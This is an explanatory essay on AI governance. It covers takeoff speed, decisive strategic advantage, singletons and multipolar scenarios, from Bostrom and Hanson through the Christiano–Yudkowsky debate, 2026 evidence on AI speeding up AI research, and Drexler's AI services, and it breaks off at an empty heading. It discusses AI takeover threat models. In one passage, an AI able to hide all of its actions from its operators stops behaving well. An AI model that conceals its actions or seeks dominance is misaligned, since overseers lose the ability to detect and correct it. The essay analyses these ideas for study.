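# Slow takeoff, AI services and the assumption of many comparable developers in AI governance

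## The expectation of a single winner in early writing on AI strategy

AI governance is the study of how governments, companies and other institutions can steer the development and use of artificial intelligence. Much of the field is concerned with future systems that outperform people at most intellectual work, and much of its advice depends on how many organisations will have such a system at about the same time. If only one does, the people who run it decide nearly everything. If several have systems of similar strength, they have to take one another into account, and there is more reason to write rules that bind them all.

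Early writers on AI strategy often expected a single winner. Daniel Kokotajlo (2019), in *Soft takeoff can still lead to decisive strategic advantage*, reported hearing people speak of an "original Bostrom/Yudkowsky paradigm", in which a single project builds a single AI that improves itself and ends up dominating everyone else. The paradigm is named after Nick Bostrom, a philosopher then at Oxford, and Eliezer Yudkowsky, a researcher at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI) in Berkeley. From 2018, a series of essays and reports argued that progress would be gradual or would spread across many systems, and governance researchers increasingly planned for several developers of similar strength. Whether those arguments were sound is a separate question from whether they caused the change in planning.

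### Takeoff, decisive strategic advantage and singleton

Most of the vocabulary comes from Bostrom's *Superintelligence* (2014). A takeoff is the period in which AI goes from roughly human-level ability to far beyond it. Bostrom starts the clock when a machine matches a representative adult with ordinary access to information and technology, and stops it when the machine vastly exceeds the combined intellect of humanity. He sorts takeoffs by how long they last: minutes to days is fast, months or years is moderate, decades or centuries is slow. (Since Paul Christiano's essay of 2018, "slow" has more often meant a takeoff in which weaker systems transform the world before the strongest arrive, and a takeoff of that kind may last only a few years.)

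Bostrom thought a takeoff of decades improbable. His reasoning starts from a ratio:

rate of change in intelligence = optimization power / recalcitrance

Optimization power is the skilled effort going into improving a system, and recalcitrance is how hard the system is to improve. Effort probably rises once a machine nears human level, because success attracts money and talent. It rises much faster after what Bostrom calls the crossover, when the system contributes more to its own improvement than everyone else combined. This accelerating progress, driven by AI improving AI, is called an intelligence explosion. To illustrate, Bostrom describes a system that doubles in power every 18 months while outsiders do the work. After the crossover, the next doubling takes 7.5 months, and the system grows a thousandfold within 18 months. He gets these figures by assuming that recalcitrance falls steadily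 as the system grows, which a sceptic could reject. He concluded that a fast or moderate takeoff looked more likely, but that nobody could rule out a slow one.

In Bostrom's terms, a project has a decisive strategic advantage when its lead in technology and other resources is large enough for it to achieve complete world domination. It might then set up a singleton. *What is a Singleton?* (Bostrom 2005) defines this as a world order with a single decision-making agency at the highest level, able to fend off any threat to its own supremacy and to control the main features of its domain, including taxes and territory. The definition would cover a world dictatorship, but also a democratic world republic, a friendly superintelligent machine that only enforces a few background rules, or even a moral code that everyone has reason to follow and enforce.

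Bostrom thought it more likely than not that life from Earth would eventually form a singleton. He saw a breakthrough in AI as only one possible route, and also pointed to the long historical trend from bands to chiefdoms to states. A singleton could end arms races and solve other problems of global coordination, but if it went bad, the whole civilisation would go bad with it, and there would be no neighbouring state to overtake it or accept its refugees.

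### Comparing the lead with the length of takeoff

The expectation of a single winner rests on comparing the duration of takeoff with the first developer's lead, meaning how much sooner it reaches a given capability than the next developer does.

Suppose every project takes the same time T to get through takeoff, and the runner-up starts a time L after the leader. If L is longer than T, the leader finishes before the runner-up starts. If L is shorter than T, their takeoffs overlap for T − L, and the runner-up has completed a fraction 1 − L/T of its takeoff when the leader finishes. Bostrom adds that a project that emerges superintelligent while its rivals are still far behind can dominate them, and would probably use that position to stop them from ever catching up.

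With a lead of six months, the comparison comes out like this:

| Length of takeoff | Time both projects spend in takeoff together | Position of the runner-up when the leader finishes |
|---|---|---|
| One week | None | About 25 weeks from starting |
| One year | Six months | Halfway through |
| Ten years | Nine and a half years | Six months from the end |

Bostrom thought that one project would almost certainly go through a takeoff alone if it lasted a week, and that several would very likely go through it at the same time if it lasted ten years. If it lasted about a year, he thought either outcome could easily happen.

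Bostrom used historical cases to explain why the speed of takeoff should matter more than the size of the lead. He examined six technologies over which the United States and the Soviet Union competed: the fission bomb, the fusion bomb, satellites, human spaceflight, intercontinental missiles and missiles with several independently aimed warheads. The second country trailed the first by between about one month and about 60 months. All six gaps are longer than a takeoff of hours or days and shorter than one of several decades. If leads in AI fall in the same range, whether there is a single winner depends mostly on the length of takeoff, so an argument about how smoothly AI improves is also an argument about how many powers will hold it. However, these are only six cases, and all involved large pieces of hardware and two rival superpowers. Bostrom thought that big software projects might be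 a closer analogy, but found it hard to give clear examples of their lags.

The comparison also leaves out much, starting with the shape of the takeoff. In the one-year case, the runner-up is halfway through the takeoff in time, but we can't infer much from that about how strong its system is. Bostrom supposed that a project takes nine months to reach the crossover and three more to reach strong superintelligence. A leader six months ahead finishes three months before its rival reaches the crossover, and may well have a decisive strategic advantage even though both projects were in takeoff at the same time. He compared them to two cyclists on a hill, where the gap widens when the one in front reaches the top and starts down the other side.

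The lead can also change. Followers copy, spy and hire away staff, and knowing that something is possible helps them do it. But a follower who falls too far behind may no longer understand what the leader is doing, and a strong enough leader could stop leaks or sabotage its competitors. Katja Grace, who ran an online reading group on the book, argued in the followers' favor in the discussion under her post *Superintelligence 7* (2014). She said that before the crossover, most of a system's improvement comes by definition from the outside world, which suggests that the outside world is improving at a similar pace.

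A lead in AI also does not amount to power over the world. In the same discussion, Christiano considered a team with a budget of a billion dollars. If its productivity rose a thousandfold, it would still be smaller than the world's militaries, and even a ten-thousandfold rise would give it only a modest fraction of the world's output. He thought it more likely that states would confiscate the assets of an economically dominant firm than that such a firm would start taking everyone else's without serious consequences. He accepted that a very fast jump in capability could bring a decisive strategic advantage, especially if it took most of the world by surprise. Bostrom expected governments to try to nationalise any project on their territory that seemed close to takeoff, which would change who the winner was but still leave only one.

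A power with a decisive advantage might also decline to use it. The United States had the only atomic bombs from 1945 to 1949 but did not try to make itself the world's sole authority by force, although Bertrand Russell and John von Neumann both advocated launching or threatening a first strike on the Soviet Union. Bostrom replied that people hold back because they dislike risking everything, fear a coup by a smaller group of insiders and are deterred by the sacrifices conquest would require, and that an artificial agent need not share any of these inhibitions. His reply is strongest where the AI itself is acting. Where an AI takes orders from a company or a government, the human reasons for restraint still apply, though Bostrom would add that a big enough technical lead weakens them by making conquest require few sacrifices.

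### Three situations called "multipolar"

People use the word "multipolar" for three situations that are easy to run together.

- Several competitors before advanced AI exists. More than one group is trying to build it, whatever the distance between them.
- Comparable developers while the building goes on. The best systems of several organisations are of similar strength at the same time.
- A multipolar outcome. Several powers, human or artificial, go on sharing control after advanced AI exists.

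Bostrom's chapter on multipolar scenarios uses "multipolar" to describe an outcome in which a society has several competing superintelligent agencies. A later draft paper on *the polarity problem* uses the word in the same way, for a future that several superintelligences shape.

Having many competitors does not guarantee comparable developers. If twenty projects started, a one-week takeoff would still leave one of them without a comparable rival. Even comparable developers might not produce a multipolar outcome. Bostrom imagined two projects that go through takeoff a few days apart and both become superintelligent. Research might by then run thousands of times faster than human research, so a lead of days could become decisive if a second breakthrough followed, such as a new weapon or a better kind of AI. Equal powers might also sign a treaty and set up an enforcement body strong enough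 to count as a singleton. Nor does an early lead guarantee a single winner. The United States was the only nuclear power for four years, but other countries then built nuclear weapons too.

The number of firms in the market is evidence of whether developers have competitors, and the gap between the firms' best models is evidence of whether those competitors are comparable. Neither is much direct evidence of who will hold power afterwards.

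### Many racers and one winner

*Racing to the Precipice* (Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman, 2013) models a race to build AI with many competitors and a single winner. Each of n teams gets a capability c, drawn at random between 0 and a ceiling μ, and chooses a level of safety precautions s between 0 (none) and 1 (complete). A team's score is c − s, so precautions slow it down, and the team with the highest score builds the first AI. That AI succeeds with a probability equal to the winner's s, and otherwise causes a disaster.

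A team values its own success at 1, a rival's success at 1 − e, and a disaster at 0, where e stands for enmity. At e = 0 a team does not mind who wins, and at e = 1 it considers a rival's success as bad as a disaster. The ceiling μ measures how much skill matters compared with risk-taking. When μ is high, a team gains little by cutting corners.

Each team settles on the precautions that serve it best given what the others do, which is a Nash equilibrium. Take the case in which no team knows any capability, its own included. If a team trims its precautions by a small amount ε, its chance of winning rises by ε/μ, and beating a rival to a success is worth s × e to it. Against that, it would have won anyway one time in n, and in those cases it has added ε to the chance of disaster. The gain and the loss balance at

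s = μ / (e × n)

or at full safety, if the formula gives more than 1. Put in μ = 1 and e = 1. Two teams each choose s = 0.5, and the chance of disaster is 50%. Five teams choose 0.2, and it is 80%. If enmity falls by half, the race between two becomes entirely safe, while the race among five still ends in disaster 60% of the time.

Armstrong and colleagues were surprised to find that information can raise the risk. In the two-team race with full enmity, the risk rises from 50% to about 67%, whether each team learns only its own capability or both teams' capabilities. A team that knows only its own capability gambles when it knows that it is weak. When all capabilities are public, the strongest team always wins, and it takes only as much care as its margin over the second team allows: s = Δ/e, where Δ is the margin, again with a limit of 1. This makes a close race dangerous. Adding teams raises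 the risk when capabilities are either wholly unknown or wholly public. But if teams know only their own capability and skill matters a great deal, extra teams lower the risk, because only weak teams gamble and a weak team seldom wins in a crowded field.

Armstrong and colleagues assume a single winner from the start, so their results are not evidence that there will be one. In their model, the race ends when the first AI appears. The other teams can do nothing more, and no later system can check the first one or repair the damage. The model also has no regulator, though they suggest that teams could agree to take more care than they would in equilibrium. Under these assumptions, having comparable developers is dangerous, so they recommend building trust, sharing discoveries, favouring technical approaches in which recklessness brings little advantage, and above all encouraging teams to merge.

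### Hanson's early case for diffuse progress

Even then, not everyone expected a single winner. In late 2008 Robin Hanson, an economist at George Mason University, debated the question with Eliezer Yudkowsky in a long series of blog posts, which MIRI published in 2013 as *The Hanson-Yudkowsky AI-Foom Debate* ("foom" is slang for an AI improving itself very quickly). In Yudkowsky's scenario, as Haggstrom (2013) summarised it, an AI becomes better than people at building AI and builds a smarter one, and the process repeats until, within weeks or perhaps hours, it produces an AI able to take over the world. Hanson did not expect the first mover to gain such a dramatic advantage. An Econlib blogger who sided with him doubted that superintelligence would come at all, but said that if it did, it would arrive in a "gradual and decentralized manner".

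Hanson argued that tools that help to make better tools are not new. Katja Grace's *Superintelligence 6* (2014) describes his example of Douglas Engelbart, a computing pioneer who proposed using computers to build a tool set that would rapidly improve itself. Hanson asked why the argument for an intelligence explosion should apply to AI but not to Engelbart's tools. He also doubted that any single project could quickly match the capacity of the whole world, a criticism he repeated in his review of Bostrom's book.

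Grace illustrated the difficulty with rough numbers. Suppose Google makes its search engine 10% faster to use. If its staff spend about 0.5% of their working time searching, the company saves 0.05% of their total working time, and its next improvement arrives 1.0005 times as fast. The feedback is substantial only if a project's own output makes up a large part of what it works with, and in most projects that share is far too small.

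Grace thought Bostrom's chapter made a weak case for a faster takeoff. Bostrom had suggested that a new human-level AI might improve quickly by reading the whole internet or by moving to far more hardware. Grace thought its builders would already have made these easy gains before it reached human level. She said a fast takeoff could still happen, but the chapter had not shown it to be likely.

Hanson thought change could be very fast by historical standards and still involve many participants. In a 1998 paper he had modelled an economy in which emulations, scanned human brains run on computers, could do skilled human work, and he concluded that world output might double in months. His post *Emulations Go Foom*, of 22 November 2008, described the kind of takeoff he considered most likely. The disagreement was over whether growth would happen in one project or across an economy.

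Bostrom started his chapter on multipolar outcomes from this kind of economy, and he did not find it reassuring. Cheap digital workers would drive wages down towards the cost of running a machine, well below what a human needs to live on. People who owned capital could become enormously rich, but many people own none. He compared human workers to horses, whose numbers in the United States fell from some 26 million in 1915 to 2 million by the early 1950s. The draft on the polarity problem reaches a more hopeful view of safety, arguing that humans are less likely to lose power when there are several superintelligences than when there is one.

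By 2014 this literature already contained a developed argument for decentralised progress, an accompanying model of the economy and pointed criticism of the case for a fast takeoff. Such arguments were therefore not new when governance researchers later began to plan for many developers.

### What a single winner would ask of governance

Someone who expects a single winner has fairly few things to do, and the first is to find the leading project and influence it. Bostrom noted that a government that only wants to keep track of the leader can concentrate its surveillance on a few of the best-resourced projects, whereas a government that wants to stop all work would have to watch a great many small ones. He also thought that private individuals would have the most influence in scenarios where the big players had not yet noticed what was happening, and suggested that activists put most of their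 planning into those scenarios, even if they thought others more likely.

The leading project then has to be careful. In a takeoff of hours or days there is no time to pass a law, so humanity depends on preparations already in place. The main one is a solution to the control problem, which is how to keep a superintelligent system to the purposes its makers intended. A long lead helps if the project knows it has one and uses some of the time to take precautions. If a rival is close behind, there is little time for them. On this view, competition is mainly a source of danger, and fewer projects are usually better.

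Control over the result has to be settled beforehand, because afterwards nobody could bargain with the winner. Bostrom distinguished the people who build a system from the people who decide what happens to it. The Manhattan Project employed about 130,000 people at its peak, but the army directed them, the government directed the army, and the government answered to an electorate that made up about a tenth of the world's adults. He favoured broad collaboration and widely shared gains, partly for fairness and partly because projects have less reason to race if everyone benefits whichever one succeeds. He thought the gains would be large enough that most people would readily agree to share them, since they would prefer one galaxy for certain to a one-in-a-billion chance of a billion galaxies.

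The obstacle was a lack of trust. Countries had run joint scientific projects, such as the Human Genome Project and the Large Hadron Collider, but mainly to share costs. In 1946 the United States offered, under the Baruch plan, to give up its nuclear monopoly to an international agency. Stalin saw that his side would be outvoted and rejected the offer. In 1986, at Reykjavík, Reagan proposed sharing American missile defence technology with the Soviet Union. Gorbachev did not believe him, noting that the Americans were unwilling to share even their milking machinery.

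## The 2018 case for slow takeoff

On 24 February 2018 Paul Christiano, then a safety researcher at OpenAI, published *Takeoff speeds* (Christiano 2018), which became the best-known argument for gradual progress. He revisited some of the points Hanson had made in 2008 and added new ones. He left out Hanson's view that intelligence is messy and has many parts, because he disagreed with much of it and thought it distracted from the strongest part of the case.

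Christiano thought the two sides disagreed mostly about what would happen before anyone built very powerful AI. He expected weaker systems to have transformed the world by then. As he understood them, people who expected a fast takeoff imagined a world that still looked much like 2018, except that someone was about to get a decisive strategic advantage.

### A test in world output

Christiano turned his view into a forecast that world output will double over a complete four-year period before it first doubles within a single year. The same should hold for longer periods, with an eight-year doubling before a two-year one. At 3% annual growth, output takes about 23 years to double. Doubling in four years requires growth of about 19% a year, far faster than the world economy has ever grown.

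One reader noticed that the forecast is true by definition if the two periods may overlap. If output doubles during 2040, it has also at least doubled between the start of 2037 and the end of 2040, unless it shrank over the first three years. The test is meaningful only if the four-year doubling has to end before the one-year doubling begins.

The word "slow" caused confusion from the start. Another reader said it suggested science fiction in which human-level robots have been around for decades, whereas Christiano meant a few years of very rapid change that people could easily fail to prepare for. *"Slow" takeoff is a terrible term for "maybe even faster takeoff, actually"*, a later forum post, adds that a smooth takeoff might well take less calendar time than a sudden one. Christiano said that on his view AI has a larger and earlier effect on the world.

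His basic argument has two premises. The first is that before anyone builds an incredibly intelligent AI, someone will probably build a slightly worse one, because crude versions of things are easier to build. The second is that the slightly worse AI would have nearly as large an effect, with economic growth almost as fast and military capabilities almost as great. If both are true, the transformation starts before the strongest systems arrive.

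Christiano also made the argument in terms of money. Suppose a project can raise some sum to train a system that could take over the world. Six months earlier, it would almost certainly have been worthwhile for someone to raise half as much to train a system that would merely transform the world, because they would have earned six months of absurd profits.

He thought the history of technology supported his view, with nuclear weapons as the biggest exception. A commenter doubted that nuclear weapons were much of an exception, at least in their effect on World War II. Some historians think the Soviet invasion of Manchuria, the firebombing of Japanese cities and the naval blockade contributed at least as much to Japan's surrender as the two atomic bombs.

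### Chimpanzees, self-improvement and missing ingredients

Much of the essay answers arguments for a fast takeoff, and Christiano thought the best of them was the comparison between humans and chimpanzees. A chimpanzee's brain is about a third the size of a human's, but chimpanzees are far worse at making technology and do no science. If evolution had been selecting for technological ability, then tripling the brain's size and adding a little fine-tuning was enough to turn an animal with almost no technology into one that dominates the planet. By this argument, an AI project might make a similar jump by tripling its hardware.

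Christiano answered that evolution selected chimpanzees for daily tasks that have little to do with the abilities that later made humans so successful. Evolution does not favor an aptitude for science before science is useful. AI developers, however, will try to make their systems useful at every stage, so he expected the AI counterpart of a chimpanzee to be much more useful than a chimpanzee. *Continuing the takeoffs debate*, a later forum post, calls this the "changing selection pressures" argument and notes that it had received little scrutiny given its influence.

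A reader pointed out to Christiano that a person of average intelligence has a brain about the size of John von Neumann's but is much worse at making technology. Christiano said his answer still applied but was a bit weaker, because evolution comes closer to selecting humans for technological ability than it does chimpanzees. He then compared going from an average person to von Neumann to making a car 50% faster. The land speed record took roughly eight years to improve by that much. If computing improves ten times as fast as heavy industry, AI would cross the gap in under a year. Christiano admitted that this seemed to undermine his point and decided that the analogy wasn't very good.

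His reply about recursive self-improvement applies the basic argument again, that AI that is mediocre at improving itself will come before AI that is great at it. A commenter argued, for example, that by the time a system can work out that it runs on chips and should therefore design better ones, engineers will already have used less general systems to optimise the chips and everything else they could find. Another participant was not persuaded, and thought it would be strange if the gains from self-improvement happened to fall exactly on an existing curve.

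General intelligence might also depend on one missing ingredient that would let whoever finds it leap ahead. Christiano saw no particular reason to expect this, since past AI applications had not depended much on single insights. A commenter suggested that the ingredient could be an algorithm in a better complexity class, meaning one whose running time grows more slowly as the problem gets bigger. With a million items, a method that needs n² steps takes a trillion steps, while one that needs n log n takes about 20 million, or 50,000 times fewer.

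Christiano asked for cases in which a discovery of this kind had mattered economically. He knew of none, and said even one would make him somewhat more sympathetic to the fast-takeoff view. The commenter could offer only an unpublished result of doubtful commercial value, and thought such jumps mostly happen on problems few people care about. That supports Christiano's argument, because he expected enormous numbers of people to care about AI.

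Christiano still gave a fast takeoff a probability of about one third, according to Astral Codex Ten's *Yudkowsky Contra Christiano On AI Takeoff Speeds*.

### Looking for jumps in the history of technology

In the same week, Katja Grace's research group, AI Impacts, published an article on the same question, and Christiano pointed his readers to it. AI Impacts later searched the history of technology for discontinuities, jumps in performance well above the previous trend. Researchers often express the size of a jump in years of earlier progress. If a record has been rising by two units a year and a new machine raises it by 50 at once, the jump equals 25 years of progress. Researchers can use this scale to compare jumps in unrelated technologies.

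Counting such jumps gives evidence about how often a technology breaks its trend, but the count depends heavily on the choice of measure. The atomic bomb was an enormous jump in explosive power per kilogram but, if the commenter on Christiano's essay was right, a much smaller one in the ability to end a war. A slow earlier trend also makes a jump look larger when its size is expressed in years of progress. If a record rises by a tenth of a unit a year, a gain of ten units counts as a century of progress, even if nobody had been trying very hard to beat the record.

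The choice of cases matters too. People remember sudden inventions, so a list drawn from memory will contain too many jumps, and its share of jumps is a poor estimate of the chance that the next technology will make one.

Even a perfect count would leave out how long a rival takes to match the jump, as the Soviet Union soon did with the fission bomb.

### Yudkowsky's objections of 2021

Yudkowsky replied to the essay passage by passage in September 2021, and then argued with Christiano directly. He accepted the first premise, saying that one can always find a precursor by looking hard enough, but he argued that this does not help if the precursor has none of the effects. He pointed out that an hour before the first nuclear reactor went critical in Chicago, the pile was almost critical. The Wright brothers built prototypes before their Flyer, but these were not aeroplanes that flew a bit more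 slowly. As far as he knew, nobody had launched a cryptocurrency a year before Bitcoin with 95% of its ideas and a tenth of its transactions.

So he mainly disputed the second premise, that a slightly worse system would have nearly as large an effect. He thought this was most clearly false for self-improvement, which he compared to a chain reaction, where each generation of neutrons produces the next. If the multiplication factor is 0.999, about one neutron in 22,000 is left after 10,000 generations. If it is 1.001, there are about 22,000 times as many neutrons as at the start. A 0.2% difference in the factor therefore determines whether the reaction dies out or explodes. If AI is like this, a mediocre self-improver may come before a great one, but only by a month or an hour.

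Thresholds can also come from an AI's surroundings. An AI that can hide only 95% of what it does from its operators has good reason to behave well, because they would catch it if it didn't. A slightly more capable AI that can hide everything lacks this reason, so a small gain in ability completely changes behaviour. The weaker system's good behaviour may even reassure the people watching it.

Yudkowsky said Christiano's discussion of chimpanzees explained why evolution's curve might not apply to AI but offered no alternative curve. He argued that humans show how a fairly small change to a brain built for a chimpanzee's life can produce a mind that builds nuclear plants, even though none of its ancestors needed to. Some designs therefore give a mind abilities in many fields at once, and AI researchers might come across one whether or not they are trying to be useful at each stage.

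He also objected to measuring any of this by world output. By 2021 scientists could design a vaccine in a day, and bureaucracy caused nearly all the remaining delay. Opening borders and building more houses would raise output enormously, but governments forbid both, and he expected them to forbid AI from building houses too. Weak AI would then barely show up in the statistics, and AI strong enough to get around the bureaucracy could also end the world. He expected growth to continue at around 5% a year until everybody suddenly died.

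Yudkowsky also thought the essay was set up to favor slow takeoff. Christiano treated smooth progress as the default, cast doubt on a series of arguments for a jump, and then returned to the default. Someone could write the opposite essay, taking fast takeoff as the default and casting doubt on the arguments for a slow one. Yudkowsky also wanted to know what specific kind of AI could double the world economy over four years without anybody building something much more general in the meantime.

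He believed events already supported his view. AlphaGo, DeepMind's Go program, had broken the trend in Go with few new technical ideas. GPT-3, a language model, and AlphaFold 2, which predicts the shapes of proteins, had surprised people who expected smooth progress.

Christiano thought Yudkowsky was greatly overestimating the discontinuity in Go progress. In his view, the way to check was to plot playing strength against research spending as well as against time. Progress jumps when a large company enters a field with only a handful of researchers, because improving something is easy when nobody has spent much on it. He expected powerful AI to come from an industry that had already invested trillions of dollars, where no one could cause a similar jump in spending.

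He also asked when self-improvement was supposed to take over. At some point people and AI together will make progress twice as fast as people would alone. The next doubling of research speed might take six months, the one after that three, and so on. Those intervals add up to only a year, so he was predicting extremely fast progress. But he could not see why AI should overtake human researchers when it doubles in ten seconds rather than earlier, when it doubles in a year, because something that is speeding up overtakes its rival when their speeds are about equal.

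How sudden a chain reaction looks depends on how long a generation lasts. If each generation of neutrons is 1.001 times the size of the last, the number of neutrons takes about 700 generations to double. That is a very short time in a reactor, but it would be a very long time in a research group that needs months for each improvement. Yudkowsky's example shows that a smooth change in design need not produce a smooth change in effect, but not that AI research has cycles short enough to catch everyone by surprise. Christiano accepted that a hard takeoff was very likely if people could not or would not use AI to speed up AI research and then one day began to.

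He also complained that Yudkowsky kept describing people as surprised by events, though Yudkowsky had made no predictions himself. Yudkowsky replied that his confident views were about a later stage, after AI had passed through a turbulent period near human level. If so, smooth progress before that stage is only weak evidence against those views.

### From smooth progress to several developers

Christiano's contrast between the two worlds mentions a decisive strategic advantage, but his test measures only output, which doesn't determine whether one developer gains such an advantage. Output might double over four years, passing the test, while a single company did most of the work and owned most of the results. Or several laboratories might reach superintelligence within weeks of one another while regulation still held the economy to ordinary growth, and that world might fail the test despite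 having many developers. At the start of the essay, Christiano counts an acceleration as slow takeoff whether it is spread over the broader economy or occurs within one large firm.

The essay sketches an argument about rivals. Christiano wrote that if a system would give its owner a decisive strategic advantage, someone could have spent less earlier, gained a considerable military advantage and used it to take the owner's assets. This works only if the earlier spender is somebody else, because a single developer could build the weaker system and use the profits to build the stronger one. Yudkowsky added that the argument assumes that everybody can control the most powerful AI they can build, and that nobody has a technical lead like the one DeepMind had at the time.

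In the 2018 forum discussion, one commenter separated two questions that "slow" and "fast" had combined. The first was how much of a lead a team needs for a decisive strategic advantage, and the second was how much time there is to solve the hard problems of making AI safe. The commenter considered each question in both calendar time and economic doublings, and used a hypothetical researcher called Alice to show that the answers can differ. Alice expects growth to accelerate, large projects to have an advantage, and operators to keep their systems under control without much difficulty. She holds the fast view on the lead in both calendar time and doublings. On safety, she holds the fast view in calendar time but the slow view in doublings, because she thinks there will be plenty of time relative to the pace of events.

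Christiano agreed that the split was useful. He thought the question about safety was several related questions, since the time available depends on which event you measure from and which task has to be finished.

The size of a lead depends greatly on which of the commenter's two clocks is used. A developer six months ahead of its nearest rival leads by about 2% of a doubling when the economy doubles every 23 years, an eighth when it doubles every four years, and half when it doubles every year. A fixed lead can therefore become more valuable as a gradual takeoff proceeds, and Kokotajlo based his 2019 objection on a similar idea.

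Others in the same discussion inferred from slow takeoff that there would be many powers. One argued that a slow takeoff is in some ways more dangerous, because several superintelligences would then be competing, some with bad aims, and the safe ones would have to keep up without cutting corners. Christiano agreed that neither kind of takeoff was strictly easier to survive, and said that plans which work only in one simple scenario will probably fail in a messy world. But the commenter had assumed that slow takeoff brings many competitors, which the argument about cruder versions does not establish. That argument does support the claim that governments and companies will see powerful AI coming and have some time to respond, which makes rules for several developers more practical if there are several.

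### The forecast against the evidence of 2026

World output has not yet doubled in four years, so nobody can score Christiano's forecast. If output first doubles in a single year during 2030, then for the forecast to be right, the four-year doubling has to run from the start of 2026 to the end of 2029, and should already have begun. The sooner very powerful AI arrives, the less time there is for a four-year doubling to happen first, however smoothly the technology improves.

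The other evidence concerns the technology itself, and much of it appeared in November 2026. In *Perplexity and Intelligence*, Pachocki (2026) published OpenAI's figures for pretraining loss, which measures how badly a model predicts unseen text before it is trained to reason or follow instructions. METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, fitted a line with one bend to these figures, leaving out OpenAI's internal model. In *Interpreting a recent acceleration in pretraining loss*, Cotra, Denain and Cunningham (2026) report that the loss on a sample of OpenAI's own code fell by about 0.022 a year until February 2026 and by about 0.156 a year afterwards, 7.1 times as fast.

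That is a change of slope without a jump in the fitted line, and it may have an ordinary cause. In the forum thread *gw's Shortform*, gw (2026) points out that OpenAI had failed to scale up pretraining for two years, and that its president, Greg Brockman, described the model released around the time of the bend as two years of research coming to fruition at once. On this account, people did the research, and the company then applied it together with computing power it had not been using. gw does not claim to be certain of this, only that other explanations have to be better. If this is right, the bend is poor evidence of AI improving AI, but it shows that a leading company in a very well-funded industry can leave large gains unused for years and then collect them quickly. Christiano's expectation of smooth progress relied on competition to prevent that.

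The data also have weaknesses. In *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence*, Mowshowitz (2026) mentions that during the period OpenAI changed how it splits text into units, and that OpenAI admits its sample of unseen data is small. Mowshowitz also mentions that the philosopher Toby Ord suspects the shape of the curve is an artefact of measurement, which Mowshowitz doubts but does not rule out.

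A larger difficulty is that loss and usefulness do not move together. In Mowshowitz's reading, GPT-4 and GPT-5.2, almost three years apart, differed little in loss, so nearly all of OpenAI's progress in that period came from later stages of training and from reasoning models, which work through a problem at length before answering. *The Case Against a Single AI Speed Limit* (Lorica, 2026) compares two OpenAI models, GPT-4o and o3, which had about the same loss but scored 127 and 149 on a general index of capability. *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* (Kaplan, 2026) explains that this happens because loss does not depend on reinforcement learning, the stage in which models learn to solve science problems and write code.

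The mismatch reversed in 2026. Techkoll's *METR föreslår förklaring till glappet mellan Open AI:s perplexitet och kapacitetsmåtten* (2026) reports that OpenAI's loss broke its trend while two broad indices of capability did not. METR tentatively suggests that models differ in how well they use additional output. Anyone who looked only at loss would see a nearly flat trend from 2023 to 2025 and a sharp break in 2026, and would misjudge how useful the models were in the first period and perhaps in the second.

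Progress on capability measures had already sped up. Epoch AI's *Have AI Capabilities Accelerated?* (2026) fits several kinds of curve to four measures and checks how well each curve predicts data left out of the fit. Three of the four measures show strong evidence of acceleration, which Epoch AI attributes to reasoning models. METR's update on public models, *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026), found that the abilities that matter for AI research are improving rapidly and becoming harder to measure.

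Christiano and Yudkowsky argued longest over what happens when AI becomes fairly good at improving AI. METR spent 11 weeks studying this inside Anthropic. It found that Anthropic's models had improved about twice as fast between October 2025 and October 2026 as in the year before, and that AI was probably the main reason the faster pace continued (Cotra, 2026, *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now*).

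Cotra estimates how much help the researchers must be getting. Progress comes from better algorithms and from more computing power for training. If each used to supply half of it, algorithms have to improve three times as fast for progress to double while computing power grows as before. If algorithms used to supply two thirds, they have to improve two and a half times as fast. Cotra allows for a range of two to three. Finding better algorithms takes both labour and computing power for experiments. If the two matter equally, so that the rate of discovery is proportional to the square root of each, labour has to rise by the square of the speed-up, or four to nine times. Cotra adds something for ideas getting harder to find and arrives at about ten times, with a lot of uncertainty. Anthropic's staff informally estimate about twelve.

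These figures call for some caution. *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* (Lorica, 2026) reports that the estimated acceleration ranges from 1.1 to 2.9 times depending on the analysis, and drops to 1.4 times when METR includes other companies' models. Anthropic also redacted much of the evidence that METR found most informative. A rival explanation may be that Anthropic was simply late in getting the benefit that OpenAI had already gotten from large-scale reinforcement learning. In a comment on the METR report in *nostalgebraist's Shortform*, the pseudonymous nostalgebraist observes that each company's models sped up about twofold once, OpenAI's in 2024 and Anthropic's in late 2025.

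If METR is even roughly right, Christiano was right about one thing that Yudkowsky disputed. AI that helps moderately with AI research has been in use for many months without turning into superintelligence, and people have had time to study it. The evidence cannot show whether there is a threshold further on. Davidson (2026) writes in *Updates from METR report* that he now strongly expects full automation of AI research to come sooner, but is only moderately more confident that an intelligence explosion will follow. A doubling of speed means that a shortage of computing power for experiments has not yet stopped the gains, but it could still do so later.

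Christiano could also be right that AI will improve gradually but wrong about how the economy will grow. Cotra says that a naive extrapolation, in which the acceleration compounds, leads to superintelligence within a year. If that happened and output soon doubled in a single year, the takeoff would not count as slow by his test, even though each model had been only somewhat better than the one before.

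Recent leads among AI developers have been short. GPT-4 led Epoch AI's capabilities index for roughly a year after its release in March 2023. No model has led for as long since, and the second-longest lead, by OpenAI's o1, lasted a little over three months. The two speed-ups that nostalgebraist describes fit this pattern, since OpenAI's let it overtake the others and Anthropic's later let it catch up. But people did most of the research during this period. If AI makes a laboratory's researchers ten times as fast, a three-month lead equals two and a half years of work at the old speed.

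## Drexler's comprehensive AI services

K. Eric Drexler, an engineer best known for his early work on nanotechnology, was more interested in what form AI would take than in how smoothly it would improve, which Christiano and Yudkowsky had argued about. His *Reframing Superintelligence* (2019) proposed comprehensive AI services (CAIS), a model in which general AI is a growing collection of bounded services, including the service of developing new services. In much early writing, by contrast, a superintelligence is a single machine that has its own goals and rewrites itself.

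The Future of Humanity Institute at Oxford published Drexler's technical report in January 2019. Drexler had already shared the text as a series of Google Docs between December 2016 and November 2018, and he says they were widely read. He thanks Christiano, Yudkowsky, Bostrom and Allan Dafoe, among others, for ideas and criticism. Dafoe later used the model in his own work on governance. People in the field could therefore have read about the idea before Christiano's essay of February 2018, although Drexler does not date the individual chapters.

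### From translation to an intelligence explosion

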